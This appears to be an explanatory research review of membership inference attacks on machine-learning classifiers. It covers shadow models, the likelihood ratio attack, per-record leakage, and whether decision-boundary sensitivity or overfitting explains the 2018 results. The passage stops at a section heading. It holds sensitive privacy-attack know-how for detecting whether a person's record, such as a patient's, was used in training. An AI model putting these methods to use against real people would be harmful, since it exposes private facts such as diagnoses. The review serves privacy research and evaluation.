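# Decision boundary sensitivity and data distribution as determinants of membership leakage

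## What is membership inference, and how is its success measured?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record and can query the model, which is called the target model. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a diagnostic model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a 78% chance of pneumonia. Suppose a hospital trained that model on its own patients, and somebody with a copy of one patient's X-ray submits it. Models tend to be slightly more confident about their training records than about new ones, so the percentage is weak evidence of whether this patient's image was in the training data. The harm from a correct guess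 depends on whose records the model was trained on. There may be none if they came from the general population. But a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work can only be trained on cancer patients' records, so learning that someone's record was used reveals their cancer diagnosis.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues used published summary statistics to infer that a particular genome was in a dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to machine learning, and its attack was right more than 70% of the time on Texas hospital discharge records. Why some models and records leak more than others is less settled. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (Truex and colleagues,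 2018) attributes the differences mainly to how far one record moves the model's decision boundary and to how the data are distributed. Testing that claim requires defining exactly what the attacker does and what counts as success.

### Classifiers and the membership game

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort records into classes such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". For each input, a classifier computes a probability for every class, called a confidence score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible inputs, where the predicted class changes.

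Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct class shrinks. Because this adjustment uses only the training records, a model usually performs better on them than on new records from the same source. This difference is called the generalisation gap, and a model with a large gap is overfitted. The simplest attack exploits the gap by guessing "member" whenever a record's loss is low.

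Researchers describe the attacker's task as a game. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, set out a version for one fixed record, which runs in effect as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger adds the record to the training set; on tails, the set stays as it is. The challenger then trains a model.
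3. The attacker receives the model and the record. The attacker may also sample from the population, but never sees the training set.
4. The attacker guesses the coin.

Many repetitions give a success rate for that record. An earlier version, by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, uses the coin differently: the challenger trains the model first, and the coin decides whether the attacker receives a random member or a fresh record from the population. Success in that game is an average over everybody's records. A patient who wants to know whether anyone could tell that *she* was in the data needs the fixed-record game. (Ye and colleagues also describe a stricter game that fixes the rest of the training set as well. It comes close to the worst case behind differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the outcome of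 training.)

### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

The attacker sees only one version of the target model, trained either with or without the record in question, and cannot directly observe how the other version would have behaved. Shokri and colleagues addressed this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target on similar data, knowing exactly which records were used. They then trained another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applied it to the target's outputs.

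One weakness of such general rules is that records differ in difficulty. A textbook X-ray may get 99% confidence from any competent model, trained on it or not, so high confidence says little about membership. An odd one may get 60% from a model that trained on it and 5% from a model that did not. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore treats every record separately:

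1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the data, half of them with the record and half without it. Carlini and colleagues used 256 in most of their experiments.
2. Feed the record to each shadow model and note p, the confidence in the correct class. Convert p to the score log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
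4. Query the target model, compute its score in the same way, and divide the score's likelihood under the "with" distribution by its likelihood under the "without" distribution. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, guess "member".

Suppose the scores for one X-ray average 3 (about 95% confidence) when it is in the training data and 1 (about 73%) when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model returns 94% confidence, a score of 2.75. That score is about 4.5 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data than if it was not, so the evidence favours membership.

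Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) note in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* that LiRA is the best possible attack on these scores when they are normally distributed. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no test has a higher detection rate at a given false-alarm rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. The practical drawback is the computation required, since the attacker has to train models with the record after choosing it as a target. An "offline" variant requires less computation because it trains only models without the record, then measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member.

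### Measures of success

Every measure in use is based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly classifies as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members. Lowering the attack's threshold raises both rates.

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Guessing scores 50%.
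- **Attack advantage** is TPR minus FPR. Yeom and colleagues show that it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2.
- **AUC** is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation.
- **TPR at fixed FPR** is the share of members detected when the threshold holds false accusations at a set level, such as 1% or 0.1%.

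For a single record, all of these follow from LiRA's two distributions. If both are normal with the same standard deviation, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score (taking the "with" mean to be the higher one), so a threshold on the ratio is just a threshold on the score. Setting that threshold to give the chosen FPR, and asking how much of the "with" distribution lies above it, gives

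TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d), where d = (mean with the record − mean without it) / standard deviation.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Tobaben and colleagues prove a more general form, assuming that the attacker knows the data distribution and has unlimited shadow models. At an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With d = 1, the TPR is Φ(−2.33 + 1) = Φ(−1.33), about 9%. With d = 3, it is Φ(0.67), about 75%. The other measures can be derived in the same way.

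| d | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | AUC | Highest advantage at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The invented X-ray above has d = 2. To keep its FPR at 1%, the attacker would have to demand a score above 3.33, or roughly 96.5% confidence, so the observed 94% would not lead to an accusation even though it favours membership. (Published values of d need some care. Carlini and colleagues divide by the sum of the two standard deviations, which makes their figure half as large for the same record.)

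### Why averages mislead

Researchers usually compute these measures over a whole dataset, so the result can look harmless even when a few people are fully exposed. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both attacks have the same overall accuracy, but A determines some people's membership with certainty, while B is practically useless.

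Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, show the reverse problem. The simple loss attack, which treats low loss as a sign of membership, reached 60% accuracy overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. Nearly all its success came from recognising non-members by their high loss, and at an FPR of 0.1% it detected no members. LiRA's accuracy was only a little higher, at 63.8%, but it detected 8.4% of members at that FPR. This is why TPR at a low FPR has become the main figure usually reported.

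A pooled true positive rate (TPR) is an average over people, so it can hide a severe leak affecting one of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical "name-and-shame" algorithm that outputs 1 if one chosen person's record is in the data and 0 if it is not. On a dataset of n records, no attack on this algorithm can achieve a pooled TPR above the false positive rate (FPR) + 1/n. The algorithm therefore looks safer as more people are added, even though it still exposes the chosen person. Real models are less extreme, but the gap between the average and the worst case is still very large. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Aerni and colleagues in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% over the population but reached 99.9%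 for individual records.

The remedy is to measure each record separately, which requires many target models. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients and computed an AUC for each record from its two fitted distributions. In all seven medical datasets, they found a small group of highly exposed patients, even though the pooled curves were close to random guessing.

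Per-record estimates also have errors. The usual procedure draws every shadow training set from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time, so the sets overlap and the models resemble each other more than independently trained ones would. Jälkö and colleagues show that this shrinks the estimated standard deviations and inflates the apparent leakage. If all the variation came from the choice of training records, sampling half the pool would multiply d by about 1.4. A record with a true d of 1 would then appear to have a TPR of 18% at an FPR of 1%, about double the true figure. They also show that applying one threshold to all records' scores gives different records different FPRs, so a reported FPR of 0.1% need not hold for any particular person.

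Researchers also disagree about how much the attacks matter in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test, so many accusations can be false even when the FPR is low. They assume that one candidate in ten is a member and require 95% of accusations to be correct. At that rate of membership, about half of the accusations would be correct for a record with d = 1 attacked at an FPR of 1%, compared with about 98% for a record with d = 3 at an FPR of 0.1%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, add that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's power, partly by attacking models that were overconfident on their training data. These are good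 reasons to doubt that a typical record is in much danger, but they apply less to the records with the largest d, and a theory of leakage has to explain the differences between records.

### Boundary sensitivity and boundary distance

The numerator of d compares models trained with the record to models trained without it. It measures boundary sensitivity, which is how much the trained boundary, or the model's output near a record, changes when that record is added to or removed from the training data. The denominator is the variation in the score due to the choice of the other training records and to randomness in training. A record is easy to detect when its own effect is large compared with that variation.

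Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. They trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in a set of emergency-department records, then compared each patient's predictions between the models that had trained on that patient and those that had not. The predictions differed significantly for 93.5% of the training records with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and for 0.8% with logistic regression, a much simpler model that draws a flat boundary. Since the data were the same, a record's sensitivity depends on the training method as well as the record itself.

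Boundary distance is how far one must alter a record before a fixed model changes its predicted class. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) bases an attack on this distance for models that return only a class, without confidence scores. The attack perturbs a record until the predicted class changes and treats a large perturbation as a sign of membership, because members typically lie farther from the boundary than non-members.

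Boundary distance and boundary sensitivity can easily differ. A textbook X-ray of healthy lungs may lie deep inside the "no pneumonia" region of every model, whether or not the model trained on it, so its distance is large and its sensitivity is close to zero. An unusual X-ray may be on the correct side only because training bent the boundary around it. It then lies close to the boundary, and the prediction would flip if the X-ray were left out of the training data. Anyone with enough queries can estimate boundary distance from a single model, whereas measuring boundary sensitivity takes at least two training runs, and usually many more because training is random.

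## What did the study that named the two factors find?

The claim that leakage depends on boundary sensitivity and the data distribution comes from Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, a later title of the paper introduced above. Most earlier attacks had targeted neural networks, but hospitals, banks and governments often prefer simpler models, such as decision trees, because people can check how these models reach a prediction. The study therefore compared how much four kinds of simpler model leak.

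Truex and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeded on many combinations of model and dataset, then explained the pattern by reasoning about how each algorithm would respond to one extra record. They did not measure boundary sensitivity, so their explanation could be wrong even if all their measurements are correct.

### The experiments

The study used seven datasets. Adult has 48,842 census records with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs. The other four come from one log of shoppers' purchases. Each record is a shopper, and each feature is 1 if the shopper bought a certain product and 0 otherwise. A clustering algorithm sorted the shoppers into 10, 20, 50 or 100 shopping profiles, which serve as the classes. Purchases-10 and Purchases-100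 therefore differ mainly in their number of classes.

The target models were of four kinds:

- A **decision tree** asks a series of questions about a record's features until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Its confidence in a class is that class's share of the training records in the leaf.
- A **k-nearest-neighbour** model stores the training records. Its confidence in a class is the class's share of the k stored records closest to the query. Here k was 5.
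- **Logistic regression** gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.
- **Naive Bayes** looks up how common each of the record's feature values is within a class, treats the features as independent, and multiplies these shares together.

The study used the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. In the main comparison, the shadow models and the attack model were the same kind of model as the target. Each figure is an average over 10 runs of 10-fold cross-validation on a random sample of 10,000 records, with each tenth of the data held out in turn. Random guessing would score 50%.

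### Differences between datasets

For each dataset, Truex and colleagues reported the in-class standard deviation (how much feature values vary among records of the same class), the number of classes, and the accuracy of the attack on decision trees.

| Dataset | Classes | In-class standard deviation | Attack accuracy on decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.1433 | 59.89% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1586 | 61.75% |
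| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.2301 | 90.44% |
| Purchases-10 | 10 | 0.3820 | 82.29% |
| Purchases-20 | 20 | 0.3873 | 88.98% |
| Purchases-50 | 50 | 0.3873 | 93.71% |
| Purchases-100 | 100 | 0.3832 | 95.74% |

They give two reasons why these properties should matter. First, a classifier divides the space of possible inputs among its classes, so with more classes the regions are smaller and fit more tightly around the training records, and one more record is more likely to move a boundary. Second, the spread within a class affects how much each record matters. If a record closely resembles the rest of its class, the model would have drawn nearly the same boundary without it, but when the members of a class are all different from each other, each may shape the boundary on its own.

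The comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 best supports the argument from spread. Both have ten classes, but CIFAR-10's photographs vary more than MNIST's digits, and the attack does far better on CIFAR-10. However, Purchases-10 also has ten classes and has much more in-class spread than CIFAR-10, yet it leaks less. Against decision trees, the attack scored 90.44% on CIFAR-10 and 82.29% on Purchases-10. Against nearest-neighbour models, it scored 68.32% and 53.78%, respectively.

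The number of classes tracks attack accuracy better than in-class spread does. Purchases-20 and Purchases-50 have the same in-class spread to four decimal places, yet attack accuracy rises from 88.98% to 93.71%. From 50 to 100 classes, the spread falls slightly while accuracy rises again, and all four kinds of model show the same upward trend across the Purchases datasets. However, MNIST has five times as many classes as Adult and slightly more spread, but attack accuracy is less than two percentage points higher. The Purchases comparison is also confounded because the total is fixed at 10,000 records, so more classes means fewer records in each.

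Across the seven datasets, attack accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.72 with spread and 0.89 with number of classes. I would not put much weight on either figure, because there are only seven datasets and four of them were made from the same shoppers' data.

Truex and colleagues say that neither property dominates, and they add the "complexity" of the data as a further factor. They do not define complexity, so it can be used to explain any exception. In-class spread is also a crude measure, because feature values can vary widely in ways that do not affect the boundary.

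The accuracies also don't show which kind of mistakes the attack made. The paper reports the attack's precision too, which is the share of records it labelled as members that really were members. If members and non-members were equally numerous, the true and false positive rates can be calculated from accuracy and precision. On trees, the true positive rate is above 99% for every dataset, so the datasets differ almost entirely in their false positive rates. The attack wrongly labelled about 80% of non-members as members on Adult, 19% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on Purchases-100. On Adult, it was therefore almost always right when it labelled a record a non-member, but right only 55% of the time when it labelled one a member. The non-members it labelled correctly were probably those the tree misclassified, which would fit the rival explanation, overfitting. These false positive rates are all far above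 the 1% or 0.1% at which researchers now evaluate attacks, so the study cannot show how many members an attacker could have identified with confidence.

### Differences between kinds of model

The same attack gave very different results on different kinds of model trained on the same data.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Logistic regression | 5-nearest-neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
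| Adult | 59.89% | 50.17% | 51.22% | 50.18% |
| MNIST | 61.75% | 54.38% | 50.59% | 50.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.37% | 67.40% | 68.32% | 50.01% |
| Purchases-10 | 82.29% | 66.82% | 53.78% | 51.00% |
| Purchases-20 | 88.98% | 80.50% | 55.92% | 51.29% |
| Purchases-50 | 93.71% | 88.60% | 59.57% | 53.49% |
| Purchases-100 | 95.74% | 90.23% | 62.19% | 57.61% |

Decision trees leak the most on every dataset. Attacks on naive Bayes models perform close to guessing except when there are many classes. The paper reports two different figures for the CIFAR-10 tree, 90.44% and 90.37%.

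A separate comparison of precision mislabels a column of seven figures copied from Shokri and colleagues as results for neural networks. Six of the figures come from models built by Google's prediction service, and Shokri and colleagues did not know what type of model that service used. Only the CIFAR-10 figure, 78%, is certainly for a neural network, and it comes from their smallest training set, 2,500 images. With 15,000 images, the median precision was 71%. The mislabelling matters because the column's 93.5% for Purchases-100 is the only result that beats the decision tree, at 92.19%. When Shokri and colleagues attacked their own neural network on purchase data with 100 classes, precision was 87%.

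Truex and colleagues explain only the two extremes, decision trees and naive Bayes, but the same reasoning works for all four kinds of model. For each one, we can consider how far the model's output on a record can move when that record is added to the training data.

**Decision trees.** Suppose a leaf contains 20 patients without pneumonia, and the new record is a similar patient who has it. If the training algorithm may keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class, it will split until she is alone in a leaf, and the model's confidence that she has pneumonia will rise from 0% to 100%. If the algorithm must keep at least 20 records in every leaf, it cannot separate her, and the confidence will rise only to 1 in 21, about 5%. If she did not have pneumonia, the confidence would stay at 0% in both cases. A tree is therefore most sensitive to records whose labels differ from those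 of similar records.

Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017) point out in *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* that removing one record can also produce a completely different decision tree. Common algorithms choose each question by how well it separates the classes, so removing a record can change which question is best, and every question below it may then change too.

In a k-nearest-neighbours model, a stored record is its own closest neighbour, so with k = 5 it supplies one of the five votes and displaces the record that would have been fifth. Confidence in the true label rises by 20 percentage points if the displaced record belonged to another class, and otherwise stays the same. With k = 1, confidence could go from 0% to 100%, as it can in a decision tree. The nearest neighbours of a handwritten digit nearly always show the same digit, so the extra vote usually changes nothing, and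 the attack scored 50.59% on MNIST. Photographs with similar pixels often show different things, which probably explains the higher score of 68.32% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can sometimes learn more about a record's membership by querying a nearby point than by querying the record itself. Long and colleagues construct a case with k = 1 in which removing a record leaves its own prediction unchanged, because its next neighbour has the same label. The removal does flip the predicted class of a second point nearby, because that point's next neighbour has a different label.

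**Naive Bayes.** Suppose 400 of the 1,000 training records in a class share some feature value. Adding another record with that value changes the share from 400/1000 to 401/1001, or from 40% to 40.06%. In general, if a share p of the n records in a class have the value, one more such record multiplies the share by about

1 + (1 − p) / (pn).

In this example the factor is 1.0015. Multiplied over 14 features, it raises the class's score by about 2%, which is hard to detect.

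The formula also shows when naive Bayes should leak. If only 2 of the 100 records in a class have some value, adding one more record with that value raises the share from 2% to almost 3%, a factor of 1.49. Adding a shopper who bought ten products that rare would raise her class's score about fiftyfold. Truex and colleagues do add the condition that there must be enough training records, and their figures support it. The attack's best result on naive Bayes, 57.61%, is on Purchases-100, where a class has about 100 records on average.

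In logistic regression, all records share one set of weights, so training can adjust the weights to fit a new record only to the extent that this doesn't raise the loss on the other records too much. Adult has 14 features and the sample had 10,000 records, so the model could barely adjust to any one person, and the attack scored 50.17%. With hundreds of features, some combinations of weights affect the new record and hardly any others, so training can fit it with little increase in the loss on the rest. More classes also make this easier, since each class has its own weights. This would explain how the same method can be nearly safe on Adult while the attack reaches 90.23% on Purchases-100.

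### Measuring the sensitivity directly

Long and colleagues had already made the missing measurement on three kinds of model. They trained each model with and without a given record, then compared the probabilities that the two versions gave each class for that record. Their measure is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the two versions' probabilities for a class, so a value of 1 means the record changed some probability by a factor of about 2.7. They used the Adult data and a purchase dataset with 836 features and 10 classes, and trained on only 1,000 records. They then attacked individual records by comparing the target model's output with the average outputs of shadow models trained with and without the record.

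| Model and data | Average sensitivity | Attack accuracy | Correlation between the two across records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, purchases | 3.40 | 85.3% | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, purchases | 2.89 | 78.9% | 0.81 |
| Naive Bayes, purchases | 0.90 | 59.6% | 0.92 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.58 | 53.4% | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.15 | 51.3% | 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes, Adult | 0.03 | 51.3% | 0.52 |

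Models with higher average sensitivity leaked more on both datasets. Within a model, the more sensitive records were usually easier to detect. The exception is logistic regression on Adult, where there was hardly any leakage to predict. Naive Bayes is not safe in general, because some records in the purchase data had a sensitivity above 1 and the attack succeeded on most of them.

An attacker who sees only a model's output cannot detect a record that does not change the output, so some link between sensitivity and leakage is true almost by definition. The link could still have been weak, since random variation between training runs might have hidden the effect of one record. The further claim that one can predict which records will be influential from the algorithm and the data needs evidence. The two studies agree about naive Bayes and logistic regression, and both find that the data matter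 as much as the algorithm. Logistic regression on purchases was far more sensitive than a neural network on Adult.

### How much do the attacker's choices matter?

An attacker has to choose which kinds of shadow model and attack model to use. Truex and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of target, shadow and attack model on each dataset. They then held one of the three fixed, varied the other two, and calculated the standard deviation of the attack's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.4 percentage points with the target fixed, 12.3 with the shadow model fixed and 13.7 with the attack model fixed. Fixing the target gave the smallest variation on all seven datasets. They conclude that the target model and its data largely determine how well an attack works, and that attacks are "transferable", meaning that an attacker can succeed without knowing what kind of model the target is.

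The averages make this pattern look more consistent than it is. In the full CIFAR-10 results, attacks on naive Bayes never exceeded 50.63%, whatever the attacker used, and their standard deviation was about 0.2 points. Attacks on trees ranged from 60.48% to 90.52%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, roughly as large as when the shadow model is fixed. The attacker's choices can therefore matter a lot, but they matter little if the target model leaks little. Naive Bayes shadow models did particularly badly against trees, never exceeding 67%.

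Matching the target is a sensible default. Using the target's own kind of model throughout came within 0.16 percentage points of the best combination on every dataset, although the best combination always mixed kinds. (The paper's list of best combinations seems to swap the target and attack model labels for Purchases-100. It names nearest-neighbour as the most vulnerable target, with 95.74% when all three models are of that kind, but elsewhere the paper gives 62.19% for that case and 95.74% for trees.) *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) later found that stronger attacks on a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 also worked best when the reference models, which serve as shadow models, had an architecture similar to the target's.

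The attacker's knowledge of the record mattered more than the quality of the shadow data. In tests on logistic regression, Truex and colleagues added random noise either to the records under attack or to the data for the shadow models. Noise in the target records reduced the attack's accuracy much more than noise in the shadow data, which had little effect, though the attack still worked when the target records contained small amounts of noise. This raises the question, which they leave open, of whether such an attack detects the record itself or only the presence of something similar in the training data.

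The researchers also tested an attack from inside a federation, a group of organisations that train separate models and pool the predictions. Three parties each trained a decision tree on their own data. One of them saw the other two parties' outputs separately and tried to tell which of the two held a given training record. The insider's precision was 73.26% on Adult, compared with 55.49% for the ordinary attack from outside, and 68.47% on MNIST, compared with 56.66%. Precision barely changed on CIFAR-10 and Purchases-10. On Adult, the insider did better when the parties' records within each class were less alike. This task differs from ordinary membership inference. The researchers had given the parties different mixtures of classes, so an insider could gain from knowing what kind of data each party held without detecting the influence of any single record.

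### What later studies of trees and tables add

The explanation for trees and naive Bayes has become standard, and the survey by Hu and colleagues repeats it. Later experiments support the part about trees but show that "decision tree" is too broad a category. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) ran LiRA with 100 shadow models on single trees, random forests and XGBoost (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far). They used six two-class datasets, mostly patient records, and varied the training settings to give more than 73,000 combinations.

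The riskiest single trees were deep and had small leaves, as the pneumonia example would suggest. In forests and XGBoost, risk also rose with the number of trees. The ranking of settings from safest to riskiest was similar on all six datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.72. Preen and Smith wrote simple rules from the results on one dataset and used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth on the others. The rules were right 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of model, compared with 80% for calling every setting safe. Preen and Smith could not predict the absolute level of risk from the settings, because it depended on the dataset. This fits the two-factor account quite well, since the algorithm's settings determine which models are riskier and the data determine how risky they are.

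They also examined the trained models for warning signs, such as very small groups of training records that all receive the same output. Models with these signs almost always leaked, but many models without them leaked too.

At the two low false positive rates tested for significance, LiRA did significantly better than guessing in only 451 and 97 of the combinations, less than 1% each time. Some of the datasets are so small that a low false positive rate allows only a few false positives, which makes significance hard to reach. Even so, the high accuracies of 2018 don't show that attackers can confidently identify the members of most tree models.

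An attacker who has the random forest itself can learn much more about its training data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) reconstructed training records from the information that a common software library stores with a forest. When every tree had trained on the full dataset, they could recover all or nearly all of it, even from a few trees. When each tree had trained on its own random sample of the records (bootstrapping), they still recovered most of the data. This goes well beyond membership inference, in which the attacker must already have the records. It also agrees with the finding by Knolle and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that individual patients affected random forests far more often than logistic regression.

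Trees may also distinguish a record from others like it, which is relevant to the question the noise experiment left open. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes attacks on several kinds of model, using non-members at different distances from the training data. The attacks generally did little better than guessing when the non-members were close to training records. Against random forests, the attacks remained very successful at distances where they failed on other models, but they also failed for the very closest non-members. One would expect this if a forest's leaves enclose small areas around individual records.

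Preferring models that people can understand may create a leak. Some organisations explain a complicated model by training a simple decision tree to imitate it. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) cites research showing that such a tree can leak more than the model it explains, and even more if it is overfitted.

The newest models for tabular data do not fit easily into the 2018 categories. TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. A user supplies labelled records together with a new case, and the model predicts its label in one pass, without further training. A "member" is then one of the supplied records. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN with LiRA on five datasets. The AUC was 0.73, and the attack detected 9.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, close to what a single record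 with d = 1 would give. When the attacker could also add records to those supplied, the figures rose to 0.96 and 75.4%.

Like nearest-neighbour models, TabPFN and TabICL keep the records and compute every prediction from them. The absence of training alone therefore cannot explain why nearest-neighbour models had low leakage in 2018. A more likely reason is that k = 5 limits each record to a fifth of the vote, whereas the other two models have no such fixed limit. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, measured leakage record by record on a dataset about health risks in pregnancy. For the most exposed record, the attack's accuracy was close to 100% with recent versions of both TabPFN and TabICL.

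## Is the leakage just overfitting?

Overfitting could be a simpler explanation for the pattern in *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks*. Without shadow models or any theory about decision boundaries, an attacker can beat chance on any overfitted model by guessing "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. If the 2018 attacks did little more than this, the datasets that leaked most may just have been the ones on which the models generalised worst.

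### The gap attack

Yeom and colleagues worked out how well this rule does. It accepts a member when the model classifies that member correctly, so its true positive rate is the model's accuracy on the training data. It wrongly accepts a non-member when the model classifies that record correctly, so its false positive rate is the model's accuracy on new data. Attack advantage is the first rate minus the second:

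advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy = generalisation gap.

Since advantage is also twice the attack's accuracy minus 1,

attack accuracy = 1/2 + gap/2.

A model that gets 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones right therefore gives the attacker 60% accuracy.

Their theorem covers other measures of error too. Suppose the loss on a record never exceeds a bound B, and the attacker guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. The attacker's advantage is then the average loss on new records minus the average loss on members, divided by B. If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attack becomes the correctness rule. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, for any kind of model or data.

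For models that predict a number, Yeom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors. If the errors on new data have twice the standard deviation of those on training data, the best attack labels a record as a member when its error is within 1.36 training standard deviations. This rule labels 83% of members and 50% of non-members as members, an advantage of about 0.32. In experiments with linear regression and decision trees, the measured advantage agreed with this theory when the attacker knew both standard deviations.

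*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) tested the correctness rule on several neural networks against an attack that guesses "member" when the confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold set separately for each class. The data were shopping records (Purchase100), hospital stays (Texas100), location check-ins (Location30) and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

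| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | 1/2 + gap/2 | Correctness rule, measured | Confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 83.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 73.7% |
| Purchase100 | 99.8% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Texas100, first model | 81.0% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Location30 | 100% | 60.7% | 69.7% | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| Texas100, second model | 99.95% | 51.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 79.0% |

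The formula matches the measured accuracy to within about a percentage point. But the confidence attack always did better, by 3 to 15 points, and the size of the gap does not predict the margin. CIFAR-100 has the smallest gap of the five, yet it leaked more to the confidence attack than Purchase100 or the first Texas100 model. The gap therefore gives only a lower bound on the leakage, which can be much higher.

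### The 2018 decision trees

Rearranging the formula gives the gap between training and test accuracy that would produce a given attack accuracy, which is twice the attack accuracy minus 1. The 59.89% that Truex and colleagues report for trees on Adult corresponds to a gap of about 20 points, and the 90.44% on CIFAR-10 to about 81 points. These gaps are calculated from the formula, because Truex and colleagues give neither the training nor the test accuracy of their trees. An attack that used more than the correctness of predictions could have reached the same figures with smaller gaps.

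There are good reasons to think the gaps were about that large. The attack labelled nearly every member a member, as the correctness rule does for a tree that classifies all its training records correctly. The study used the scikit-learn library, whose trees by default keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class, and it mentions pruning only as a possible defence. Such a tree assigns 100% confidence to its prediction for every record, so its output on a record reveals only whether the predicted class is right. An attacker who queries just that record can therefore hardly improve on the correctness rule.

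On this reading, the attack's false positive rates, such as 80% on Adult and 19% on CIFAR-10, are the trees' test accuracies. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) reached 85% on Adult with neural networks in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, so 80% is believable for an overgrown tree. The 19% on CIFAR-10 is also believable, because a tree that splits on single pixels should classify photographs poorly.

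This weakens the evidence for the 2018 claim. More classes and more varied records within each class both make the task harder. They lower test accuracy, but a fully grown tree still fits its training data perfectly, so the gap between training and test accuracy widens. The datasets would then rank in much the same order by attack success even if the decision boundary had no separate effect.

Truex and colleagues discuss the overfitting explanation only briefly. They cite Yeom and colleagues' conclusion that leakage does not require overfitting, and they object that the attacker in that work must know the model's average training loss. That objection does not apply to the correctness rule, which needs only the predicted class. Even if some models leak without overfitting, these trees may have leaked because of it.

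### A leak with no gap

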